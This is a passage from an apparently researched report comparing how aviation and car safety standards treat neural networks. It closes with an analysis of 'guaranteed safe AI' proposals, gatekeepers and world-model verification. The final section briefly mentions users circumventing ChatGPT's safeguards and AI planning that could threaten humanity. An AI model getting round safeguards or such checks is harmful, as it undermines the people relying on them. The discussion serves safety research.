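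Joby Aviation is developing an air taxi. Joby engineer Jean-Guillaume Durand told the panel Evans reported on that the company's autonomy software uses machine learning for only three functions: navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. The other functions use classical methods. Durand added that if a model fails, surrounding layers of hardware and software should detect the failure, alert the pilot and fall back to a safe mode.

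The three functions supply information that the rest of the software needs. If the obstacle detector misses a vehicle on the taxiway, a conventional route planner can meet all its requirements and still steer the aircraft into it. Navigation without GPS is also hard to monitor, because it is needed when GPS, the most convenient independent check on position, is unavailable.

Run-time assurance therefore lets conventional software override the network wherever conventional sensors can measure the danger. When a network steers a drone inside a geofence, it affects how well the drone does its job, but the monitor is responsible for keeping the drone inside. In perception, conventional software may control every action and still depend on a network for information about the surroundings. Independent sensors such as radar can reduce this dependence if they detect the same hazards and fail for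 different reasons.

A monitor can also intervene when it doesn't need to. If it raises a false alarm once in 100 hours and the network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, ten out of every eleven interventions are unnecessary. Some will create new risks, such as stopping an aircraft on a runway while another is about to land. ASTM advises developers to set an acceptable rate of false alarms and to prevent rapid switching back and forth. The F-16 system limits unnecessary interventions by waiting until after a pilot would normally have pulled up. A fighter can wait that long because it can pull up very hard, but an airliner full of passengers would need to start earlier and so would have more false alarms.

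The fallback can also be the hardest part to build. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight needs a fallback that can keep flying and eventually land. If the aircraft can find the runway only with a camera, the fallback has the same perception problem as the network it replaces.

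## Car safety standards and the self-driving cars on the road

Neural networks are used much more in cars than in aircraft, partly because a car in trouble can usually stop. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities and rely on networks to find pedestrians and predict what other drivers will do. The car standards do not prohibit developers from using networks at any safety level.

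### Malfunction and functional insufficiency

ISO 26262 deals with *malfunction*, where part of the car stops working or does something its designers did not intend, because a component broke or someone made a mistake in development. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with *functional insufficiency*, where every part works as built but the function is not good enough for the situation.

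Suppose a car brakes automatically when a neural network detects a pedestrian in its camera images. The network meets its requirement to detect 99.9% of the pedestrians in a set of test images. One evening a man in a long silver rain cape crosses the road. No training image showed such a cape, so the network classifies him as background and the car hits him.

An engineer applying ISO 26262 would find no fault behind this crash. The camera delivered a sharp image, the processor did the arithmetic correctly, and the weights in memory were the ones the developer had approved. The network also met its requirement, which allowed it to miss one pedestrian in a thousand. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) quotes the standard's definition of a hazard as harm "caused by malfunctioning behaviour of the item", which excludes this crash. The definition would cover the same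 crash if a programming mistake had caused it by cutting off the top half of every image.

ISO 21448 calls the cape a *triggering condition*, meaning a circumstance that exposes a weakness in the function. Developers look for such conditions by analysis and by test driving. They can then add images of capes to the training data, add radar, which does not depend on how clothing looks, or limit the car's speed at night. They also have to show that harm from conditions nobody has found yet is rare enough. To do this, they choose an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum rate of crashes, and work out how much testing would support it. ISO 21448 does not grade this work with an ASIL.

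In January 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, reported that reflective clothing could keep some cars' automatic braking from responding to a pedestrian.

The best-documented case is the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers also hadn't accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The backup driver was looking at a phone. Nothing in the car was broken, and part of the insufficiency lay in conventional rules that people had written, such as the one for discarding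 earlier positions.

The boundary between malfunction and insufficiency is less clear for a neural network than for other software. Salay and colleagues count a flawed training set as a fault, like a programmer's mistake, but they point out that every training set is incomplete. An engineer could therefore describe the capes missing from the training set as a mistake in collecting data or as a limit of the method.

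### How much of ISO 26262 applies to a network

Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software, lists development methods and marks each as highly recommended, recommended or neither, depending on the ASIL. For example, it highly recommends independent parallel redundancy at ASIL D but only recommends it at ASIL C. A developer may use a different method and explain why it serves the same purpose, which gives developers more freedom than the objectives in DO-178C do.

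Salay and colleagues counted 75 methods in the first edition, from 2011. Of these, 34 apply to individual software units and the rest to the architecture that connects them. The researchers assumed that a developer would use a network only as a unit, inside an architecture that people had programmed, and sorted the 34 methods by whether they would still work:

| Result | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
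| Applies as written | Testing values at the edges of the permitted range | The tester doesn't need to know how the unit works inside |
| Applies if adapted | A walk-through, in which reviewers go through the code together | Nobody can follow a network's reasoning by reading its weights |
| Does not apply | A rule against using the same variable name twice | A network has no equivalent of variable names |

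About 40% of the 34 methods do not apply to neural networks at all. Many of the highly recommended methods do apply as written, but mostly at the lower ASILs, so the standard fits networks worst at the highest-risk levels.

The count does not measure how much safety is lost, because a naming rule contributes far less to safety than a design review. Salay and colleagues suggest that the standard should state each method's purpose and let developers achieve it in other ways. For example, the naming rule makes code easier to understand, so the standard could ask for any accepted technique that does this. Developers of a neural network would then need a technique that makes the network easier to understand, but heat maps and similar tools provide only part of what a reader gets from clear code.

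Like Goodloe, the researchers doubt that engineers can fully specify what a camera should recognise. They recommend conventional programming for functions that engineers can specify completely, and machine learning, with partial specifications, for perception. For example, specifying that no pedestrian is more than nine feet tall would remove some false detections, but it would not help the system detect the man in the cape.

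They advised against *end-to-end* driving, in which one network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands. ISO 26262 assumes that a system has stable parts with separate jobs. Any such parts inside an end-to-end network emerge during training and may change when the developer retrains it. In some cases, an end-to-end network also needs exponentially more training examples than a system built from separate parts. A follow-up report, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), reviewed each requirement in Part 6 and proposed additions where it found gaps. Despite the advice against end-to-end driving, Tesla adopted the approach in 2024 for its Full Self-Driving driver assistance system.

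### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

In December 2024 ISO published guidance specifically for learned components, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. The original proposal, BSI's *Road Vehicles -- Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, was meant to fill the gaps in ISO 26262 and fit with ISO 21448. The published document adapts ISO 26262 to AI malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 to AI insufficiencies. An engineer investigating the cape crash could therefore use one document without first deciding which kind of failure it was.

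ISO 21448 covers only functions that need to be aware of their surroundings, such as emergency braking. ISO/PAS 8800 also applies to some functions that don't, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance.

Developers start with the hazards engineers have identified for the whole vehicle and turn them into *safety requirements* for the AI. These define the inputs the AI must handle, the errors that matter and the thresholds for measuring them. For the pedestrian detector, missing someone in a single frame may be harmless, but missing them for a whole second may not be. A useful requirement would then limit how long a miss can last, which an average detection rate does not do.

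Under the *dataset life cycle*, developers manage data much as they manage software under older standards. They analyse how flaws in the data could cause harm, write requirements for the dataset, design and collect it, check the result, and maintain it while the cars are in use. After the cape crash, they would add images of capes, retrain the network and validate it again before sending it to the cars. The life cycle resembles the data objectives in EASA's learning assurance, but ISO/PAS 8800 puts much more emphasis on collecting data from vehicles in service.

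The specification also describes *architectural measures*, such as redundant components and monitoring. A draft from August 2024 also lists heat maps and interpretable internal features in an annex of optional examples.

Finally, the developer writes an *assurance argument* that explains why this evidence shows the AI is safe enough, and re-evaluates it periodically after the cars go on sale. ISO says detailed requirements for reaching an acceptable risk are "not possible" because uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes so quickly. A company that follows the whole specification may therefore still have to decide for itself how many pedestrians its detector may miss. ISO already lists the document for revision.

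### UL 4600 and the safety case

UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, is for vehicles that drive without human supervision. To meet it, the developer must write a *safety case*, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a particular use.

The top claim might be that a robotaxi is safe enough to carry passengers on city streets in Phoenix. A supporting claim would be that the car detects pedestrians in time to stop. The evidence could include test results, and the argument would be that those tests represent the pedestrians the car will meet in Phoenix. An independent assessor then looks for missing claims and weak evidence.

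UL 4600 gives developers long lists of topics to address and common mistakes to avoid. Developers can dismiss many of the topics as irrelevant but have to justify doing so. The lists combine what engineers have learned from many projects, which makes them more useful than one team's brainstorming. They still have the same weakness as the level A study of runway alignment, whose argument could be no stronger than its list of failure conditions.

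The standard also requires measurements that could show that a claim in the safety case is false. If the safety case includes the claim that the car never fails to detect a nearby pedestrian for more than half a second, every longer failure in service is evidence against that claim, even if nobody gets hurt. The developer can then correct the car or the argument before a crash.

EASA will not initially accept a neural network above level C in aircraft, but neither ISO/PAS 8800 nor UL 4600 sets such a limit for cars. ISO/PAS 8800 applies wherever a developer assigns safety requirements to AI, whatever the ASIL. UL 4600 covers vehicles that steer and brake with nobody at the wheel, and steering failures can call for ASIL D, the highest level. ASIL decomposition may still let a car maker develop the network itself to a lower level.

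A safety case can also contain errors that a checklist would catch, because the company that wrote it wants it to succeed. Much therefore depends on the assessor, and UL 4600 lets a company's own staff do the assessment if they are sufficiently independent. No federal rule requires American companies to use the standard.

### Deployment in the United States

American car makers certify their own vehicles, including those with learned perception and planning, and no federal safety standard tests whether an automated system drives well. Some states require permits, and California suspended Cruise's in October 2023 after one of the company's robotaxis dragged a pedestrian.

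The federal regulator, NHTSA, mostly acts after cars are on the road. It can investigate defects and press for recalls, and since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. But Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, note that no national rule requires companies to report how far their cars drive. Without mileage, nobody outside a company can calculate its crash rate. Waymo was the only company running driverless cars that published enough mileage data for their study.

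Waymo (2026) says its system undergoes a formal safety review before it drives on public roads, and has published the criteria. The company separately says that it bases the decision to deploy on its safety case and uses crash statistics as a later check. This follows the logic of UL 4600, except that Waymo decides whether its own case is good enough.

### The UN regulation

Most other large car markets approve vehicles before sale, and they have agreed on common rules for automated driving. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted matching sets of requirements under two treaties, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

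| | 1958 agreement | 1998 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | UN Regulation, provisionally No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation |
| Who voted for it | More than half of the 62 parties, unanimously | 13 countries, including the US, Canada and China |
| Must other members accept an approval? | Yes | No |

The regulation under the 1958 agreement was not yet in force in early December 2026. United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July that the regulation would count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them objected within six months. If there are still 62 parties, blocking it would take 13 objections by the end of January 2027.

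A manufacturer will need a safety management system, meaning audited procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the vehicle's life. It must also test the automated driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, write a safety case, and monitor and report how the cars perform in service. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

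The forum did not define that standard with a single number. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the safety case as the draft's central method. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests. Two approval authorities could therefore reach different conclusions from similar evidence. In September 2026, the forum was still revising a guidance document on interpreting the rules.

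China's own mandatory standard, which was awaiting approval in June, adds uniform test scenarios to the UN's methods, according to Beijing Daily's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026). Fixed scenarios make it easier to compare manufacturers, but a developer can tune a network to scenarios it knows in advance. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, describes the UN rules as the start of an evolving framework and not a "definitive validation of this technology".

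### Driver assistance in Europe

The new UN rules do not cover systems that need an attentive driver, even if a large network does nearly all the driving. Those systems come under UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024. It requires the manufacturer to monitor whether the driver is paying attention, and it combines an audit of the company's safety work with tests on tracks and public roads. As under the rules for driverless cars, assessors judge how the whole system behaves, and the manufacturer does not have to trace a network's weights to requirements.

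If a function does not fit the existing rules, an EU country can approve it under an exemption for new technology. The manufacturer must show that the function is at least as safe as the rules require. The approval is valid only in that country at first, but other EU countries may accept it, and the European Commission can extend it to the whole EU.

Tesla chose a combination of these routes for Full Self-Driving and applied for approval in the Netherlands. In November 2025 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, said it expected Tesla to demonstrate compliance in February 2026 but did not promise to approve the system. By then, Tesla had been selling the same kind of system to American drivers for several years without asking any federal agency for approval.

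### How many miles would show that a car is safe

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove themselves. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the sample-size formula for tests without failure, showing with 95% confidence that a car does no worse takes:

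3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles without a death

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. If the two rates were similar, estimating the fleet's rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show the same for injuries. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone before selling them.

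Strictly speaking, each software update restarts the mileage count, as retraining does. Combining miles from different versions will make the latest version look less safe than it is if the updates are improvements, but it could also hide a fault that an update just introduced.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure. Waymo compares its crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The counts below follow from its published percentages.

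| Crashes involving | Human drivers (estimated) | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |

The comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo did best at intersections, with 15 injury crashes between vehicles, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end collisions, with 88 for Waymo and 169 for human drivers, and these made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

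Three serious crashes is a small number, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between Waymo and human drivers. Even if Waymo's true average for this distance were almost nine, near the top of the plausible range, it would still have about 85% fewer serious crashes. A bigger concern is that Waymo relies on police reports to decide which injuries were serious. It marks a case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time, so the count of three could rise.

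The human baseline uses crashes on surface streets that drivers reported to the police. Waymo adjusts it towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For the "any injury" row, Waymo also adjusts for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

In an independent check for IIHS, Teoh and colleagues read the crash reports that companies filed from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes met that standard, because companies must report even tiny scrapes. This method is subjective, but it doesn't require an estimate of how many crashes human drivers fail to report.

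Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports an 81% reduction in injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure.

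The results for individual cities vary more. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies cover different years and kinds of crash, and IIHS did not adjust for where in the city Waymo drives. Downtown streets tend to have more crashes than suburban ones, so the lack of adjustment probably explains part of the difference between the two San Francisco figures.

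Both comparisons have other limits. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo's cars often travel empty, so there are fewer people to injure, and that they did not use freeways during the IIHS study. Quartz (2026) adds that they drive only on roads Waymo has mapped in advance. The baseline is also the average driver, which includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. The UN standard is the performance of a competent driver, which is harder to match, though a reduction of 80% or more leaves a large margin for meeting this stricter standard.

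Waymo's record is not yet enough to establish whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles applies only if there are no deaths over that distance. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in one of the others. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but a count of deaths regardless of fault has to include this one. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. The national death rate is also a poor baseline for city streets because it includes rural roads and freeways.

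These figures describe Waymo's whole system, which combines neural networks with laser sensors, radar, detailed maps, conventional software and staff who can advise a car remotely. They show that a car with networks in essential roles can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but they don't show how reliable the networks are by themselves.

### Tesla

No comparable figures exist for Tesla's Full Self-Driving. Owners have driven billions of miles with it, but they are supposed to watch the road and take over when it makes a mistake. Its crash rate therefore reflects the system and the driver together.

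NHTSA's most complete findings concern Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system. Its investigation, which ended in April 2024, reviewed 956 crashes. In at least 13 fatal ones, foreseeable misuse by the driver appeared to play a part. The agency concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, given how freely they could use it. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add warnings and checks, and NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether these were enough.

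In 2017, Salay and colleagues described how drivers come to trust a system that usually works and stop watching it, so people can get hurt even though neither the car nor its software has malfunctioned. ISO 26262's definition of a hazard excludes such cases, but NHTSA could still treat Autopilot's design as a safety defect.

Two later investigations concern how Full Self-Driving drives. NHTSA opened the first in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. It asked whether the system can detect when visibility is too poor for its cameras. The second began in October 2025 and covered about 2.9 million cars. NHTSA had 58 reports of traffic violations, including running red lights and driving into oncoming lanes. Such reports justify an investigation but do not establish a defect. Both investigations concern functional insufficiency and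 began after the system was in millions of cars.

### Why cars and aircraft differ

Car makers have put neural networks in charge of tasks that aviation regulators would not yet consider assigning to them. The two industries differ in several other ways, so this contrast alone does not show that aviation is too cautious or that the car industry is reckless.

An airliner crash can kill hundreds of people, while most fatal car crashes kill one or two. Regulators also hold aircraft and cars to different standards. Assuming an average speed of 30 miles per hour, American driving results in about 3 deaths per 10 million hours. That is about 300 times the limit for a single catastrophic failure condition in an aircraft, and about three times what British regulators once allowed for all of an aircraft's system faults combined. A network could therefore drive better than people do and still fall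 far short of what level A requires. Better driving could also save many lives, whereas a network could improve airliner safety much less because airliners are already so safe.

Being able to stop helps cars a great deal, but it does not always work. In the Cruise crash, another car threw a pedestrian into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath. Moving out of traffic was meant to be safe, but the software had misclassified the collision.

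Larger fleets accumulate evidence faster. At 25 miles per hour, Waymo's 271.3 million miles took about 11 million hours, which a fleet of 100 airliners flying 3,000 hours a year each would need 36 years to match. Robotaxi companies had about 8,000 vehicles in China and the United States in 2025, enough to measure injury rates directly. No aircraft fleet could demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour that way. But the people on the road with the first robotaxis faced a risk nobody had measured, and a bad update can put the same mistake into every car at once.

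The law also differs. An American car maker decides for itself whether its cars are safe enough, and answers to NHTSA and the courts if it was wrong. So the lack of a limit on network size in American cars does not mean that a regulator examined large networks and found them safe enough.

Under the UN regulation, authorities will have to approve driverless cars before sale, but the regulation sets no ceiling on networks and relies on a safety case for the whole driving system. Prior approval therefore does not fully explain aviation's ceiling either, since regulators can require evidence in advance without requiring anyone to trace or read the software. This is easier for cars because human drivers provide a measurable and fairly low standard to beat.

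Waymo's success is also weak evidence that the American approach works in general. Uber and Cruise developed their cars under the same federal system, and both programmes shut down after their crashes. The company with the longest record will tend to be the one that took the most care or had the most luck. Other companies' results could show which of these explains Waymo's record, but most of them do not publish the mileage needed for a comparison.

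## Does this experience support building AI from verifiable components?

Some researchers want AI in general to follow aviation's example. Their reasoning depends on five claims:

1. The graver a component's possible failure, the more certifiers want to see how the component works.
2. A trained network cannot show them this.
3. Regulators therefore keep networks out of the most critical functions.
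4. That restriction makes vehicles safer.
5. What holds for narrow functions in vehicles also holds for general-purpose AI, meaning systems like ChatGPT that answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer.

If all five claims are true, people should build AI from parts they can inspect and verify whenever its failure would be grave. Experience in aviation largely supports the first three. It is much harder to establish that the restriction improves safety, or that the lesson applies to general-purpose AI.

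### What certifiers ask for and what networks can supply

At higher levels, DO-178C adds objectives that mostly concern a program's design and code, so aviation certifiers want to see more of a component's workings when its failure would do more harm. But they aim to be confident that the component is safe, and inspection is only the traditional way to gain that confidence. The FAA's six characteristics for neural networks are all measurable properties, and under the new UN regulation, authorities will judge a driverless car largely by its safety case.

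Certifiers cannot see how a large network interprets images. This matters less for small networks like the ones for ACAS Xu, because a solver can check their behaviour. Networks are also excluded less broadly than the argument implies. EASA's ceiling at level C is an initial limit that the agency plans to review, and the car standards have no equivalent.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Conventional software pushed the nose down in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. To counter this, Boeing added a function called MCAS that lowered the nose by moving the horizontal tail.

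In the original design, MCAS activated only when both the angle of attack and the acceleration were high, and it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to slow flight, where acceleration is normal, by dropping the acceleration condition and raising the limit to 2.5 degrees. This left MCAS relying on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. It could also act again five seconds after the pilots had corrected it.

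In October 2018 a sensor on a Lion Air flight read about 21 degrees too high. The crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before losing control. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed the following March after another false reading. Investigators did not trace either crash to code that failed to meet its requirements.

The mistake was in the safety assessment. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the tail movement but not the sensor failure, so the test pilots did not face the false stall warning or the airspeed and altitude alerts that occurred in the accidents. If Boeing had rated the activation as catastrophic, the FAA's rule that no single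 failure may cause a catastrophe would have prohibited reliance on one sensor.

A network trained to do what MCAS was supposed to do could have had the same fault. EASA's ceiling might not have excluded such a network, because it depends on the same kind of assessment. A "major" failure corresponds to level C, where EASA is prepared to consider networks.

The case also shows how readable software helps. According to a US House committee, a Boeing engineer asked in 2015 whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. An engineer can raise that question just by checking which signals the function uses. After the crashes, Boeing could state the defect precisely and correct it with a few rules. MCAS now compares both sensors and does nothing if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises, and it cannot move the tail further than the pilots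 can counteract. A developer could not write such rules into a network's weights, but could place them around the network as conventional software.

### Whether DO-178C makes aircraft safer

DO-178C covers the path from requirements to code and leaves the hazard assessment to others. Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit*, a NASA study of the standard's reasoning, identifies the assumption behind this division: if engineers have good reason to believe the software is correct, they also have good reason to believe it won't contribute to unsafe conditions. The assumption holds only if other engineers have assessed the hazards properly, given the software the right requirements, and analysed any new requirements that arise during development. Boeing's hazard assessment was wrong, so correct software was not enough to prevent unsafe conditions.

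Like Rushby, Holloway found little rationale in DO-178C for its objectives. The standard's first edition appeared in 1982, but the FAA and NASA began sponsoring an attempt to reconstruct the whole argument behind it only in 2012. *Explicate ‘78*, a later paper from the project, sets out an explicit version of the argument, so other people can look for weak steps in it. The paper does not test whether software developed under the standard is safer.

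As a first step, Holloway sorted the 71 objectives for level A. About 21 would support the claim that the software is correct, 36 would support confidence in that claim, and 14 would supply context. Statement coverage is one of the 36, because a program can meet all its requirements even if the tests never ran some of its lines. Likewise, a network may be correct even though its developer cannot measure coverage meaningfully, but the developer then has less reason to believe that it is correct.

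Defenders of the standard reply by citing the accident record. Holloway, like Rushby, knew of no fatal airliner crash that anyone had attributed to a software error, and noted that software had prevented many accidents. For example, warning systems that rely heavily on software had nearly eliminated crashes in which a crew flew a sound aircraft into the ground, which were once among the most common.

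This record is long enough to count as serious evidence. If 25,000 airliners each fly 3,000 hours a year, they reach 3 billion hours in 40 years. By the 3/p formula, that many hours without a failure would support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. But the record doesn't show how much DO-178C contributed. Airliners also have redundant computers, trained pilots and designs that change slowly, and there is no comparison fleet flying with software developed under looser rules. Rushby (2016) said in a talk that "We don't really know why DO-178B worked" and that this makes it difficult to predict the effect of changes in aircraft or development methods.

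The record also depends on what people count as a software error. Rushby's slides attribute several cases to faulty software requirements. One example is a Qantas Airbus A330 that twice pitched down without warning in 2008, injuring more than 100 people. Its flight control computers had a method for ignoring false angle-of-attack readings, but the method failed when brief spikes in the data arrived 1.2 seconds apart. If such cases and the 737 MAX don't count, the record shows only that airliner software rarely departs from its requirements. Neural network developers cannot yet match that considerable achievement, but passengers' safety also depends on the requirements being correct.

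### What it costs to keep out a better function

Suppose a landing aid that uses a neural network would prevent ten crashes per million flights in small aircraft and cause one. If each flight lasts an hour, the aid causes crashes at 1,000 times the limit for a catastrophic failure in a large aeroplane. A certifier who applied that limit would reject the aid, and small aircraft would have nine more crashes per million flights than with it. On airliners, which crash far less often, the same aid might prevent only one crash per ten million flights. It would then cause ten times as many crashes as it prevented.

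Whether excluding networks makes travel safer therefore depends on how dangerous travel is without them. Waymo's crash record suggests that a rule against networks in its cars would have led to more injuries. Aviation has no comparable figures because networks have not yet performed the functions that regulators bar them from. One way to account for such benefits is EASA's proposal to lower the required assurance level for systems that make operations safer overall.

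The case for excluding neural networks is strongest where a conventional program already does the job well, as in engine control, because a network would add uncertainty for little gain. The case is much weaker for perception, where there may be no conventional program to use instead and the alternative is a human pilot who may be tired or unable to see well in fog.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Certifying a vehicle function starts with information that nobody has for a general-purpose AI. Engineers can list an aircraft's functions, work out what would happen if each one failed, and state the conditions in which a landing system will operate. A general-purpose AI has no fixed list of functions, so a certifier cannot give it one assurance level, and its users may ask it to do almost anything.

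Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that AI should still meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants once its failures could be as serious. They don't think tests alone can show this. ChatGPT's developers spent months evaluating it, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that developers provide a quantitative guarantee instead, which has three parts:

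| Part | Purpose | Nearest equivalent in aviation | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world | Assumptions about the aircraft and its operating conditions | A simulator that is itself a neural network | A model proved consistent with the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | Safety requirements | The intuitions of a panel of people | A complete formal account of what people want |
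| Verifier | Shows that the AI meets the specification in the world model | Tests and formal methods | Improvised tests | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

The guarantee can only be as reliable as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate this with a proof that covers n steps and a model that has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. The real system then meets the specification with a probability of at least:

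(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million, the guarantee is about 99% over 10,000 steps but only 37% over a million. A system that runs for years needs either an extremely accurate model or some way to notice when the model stops being accurate.

In one proposed design for a driverless car, the specification would be a ranked set of rules, and the world model would describe the car, other road users, the weather and the roads. Monitors would check that the model's assumptions still held, and if they did not, a backup system that meets a smaller set of safety rules would take over. This use of monitors and a backup is close to run-time assurance in aircraft. The design also avoids part of the specification problem in perception, because engineers can define a collision mathematically even though they cannot define what a pedestrian looks like.

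The proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* does not require anyone to understand the AI itself, as long as the verifier can show that the AI's outputs meet the specification. Ideally, though, people should be able to understand the world model. The argument from aviation treats inspection and verification as a single requirement, but the proposal requires only verification. The paper mentions replacing networks with verified conventional software as one option among several.

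The idea has since led to larger research efforts. Dalrymple became the director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It centres on a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI act in a setting such as a power grid only after checking the action against a world model and a specification. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the paper, founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025. It is developing an AI that estimates how likely statements are to be true but takes no actions. This AI could be used to block dangerous actions by other systems.

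### Objections and replies

The first difficulty is specifying harm. Engineers can write a requirement that an aircraft must stay between the edges of a runway. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a rule against giving "harmful" advice is far harder to write, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person and the situation, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could substitute something easier to measure, but a capable AI that optimises for that measure may find actions that satisfy it and still do harm.

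Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) focuses on the world model. Its main point is that a proof applies to symbols, and the physical world may not behave like them. NASA engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, which gave them a guarantee about the program but not the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

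Living things are even harder to model. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also worked on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, have proposed that machines for making DNA should come with a proof that they cannot produce anything dangerous. Dickson replies that predicting the effect of a new virus would require a simulation of the human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading project simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Researchers would also need to know the body's starting state. A map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of the whole brain at that level of detail would take up 1.4 million petabytes.

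Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software, makes a related objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. A developer who proves that an AI is safe within a world model still has to convince everyone that the model matches the world, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort working out directly what could go wrong. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that networks with billions of weights are far too large for verification tools, and that a proof may not apply to the real network if it treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact. Solvers can now verify some large image classifiers, but only for small changes to particular images.

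A commenter on Dickson's essay replies that Dickson attacks an exaggerated version of the proposal. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests machines that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. Such a machine would have to compare each order with a list, and nobody would need to simulate a body. This is a good reply for known pathogens, but the guarantee would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list, just as a drone's geofence depends on someone having already drawn the boundary.

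Dalrymple and colleagues give several answers to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. A world model can include its own uncertainty. It doesn't have to predict what a person will do, because the verifier can check that the AI is safe for every response in a wide set. That would work for a car, which can leave room for a pedestrian to step either way. For an AI that gives advice, the set would have to include people who misuse the advice, and the verifier might reject almost all useful advice.

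They also argue that if an AI can plan reliably enough to threaten humanity, people must be able to build world models accurate enough to check it. This does not follow, because a dangerous AI needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, while the verifier has to rule out every harmful plan in advance.

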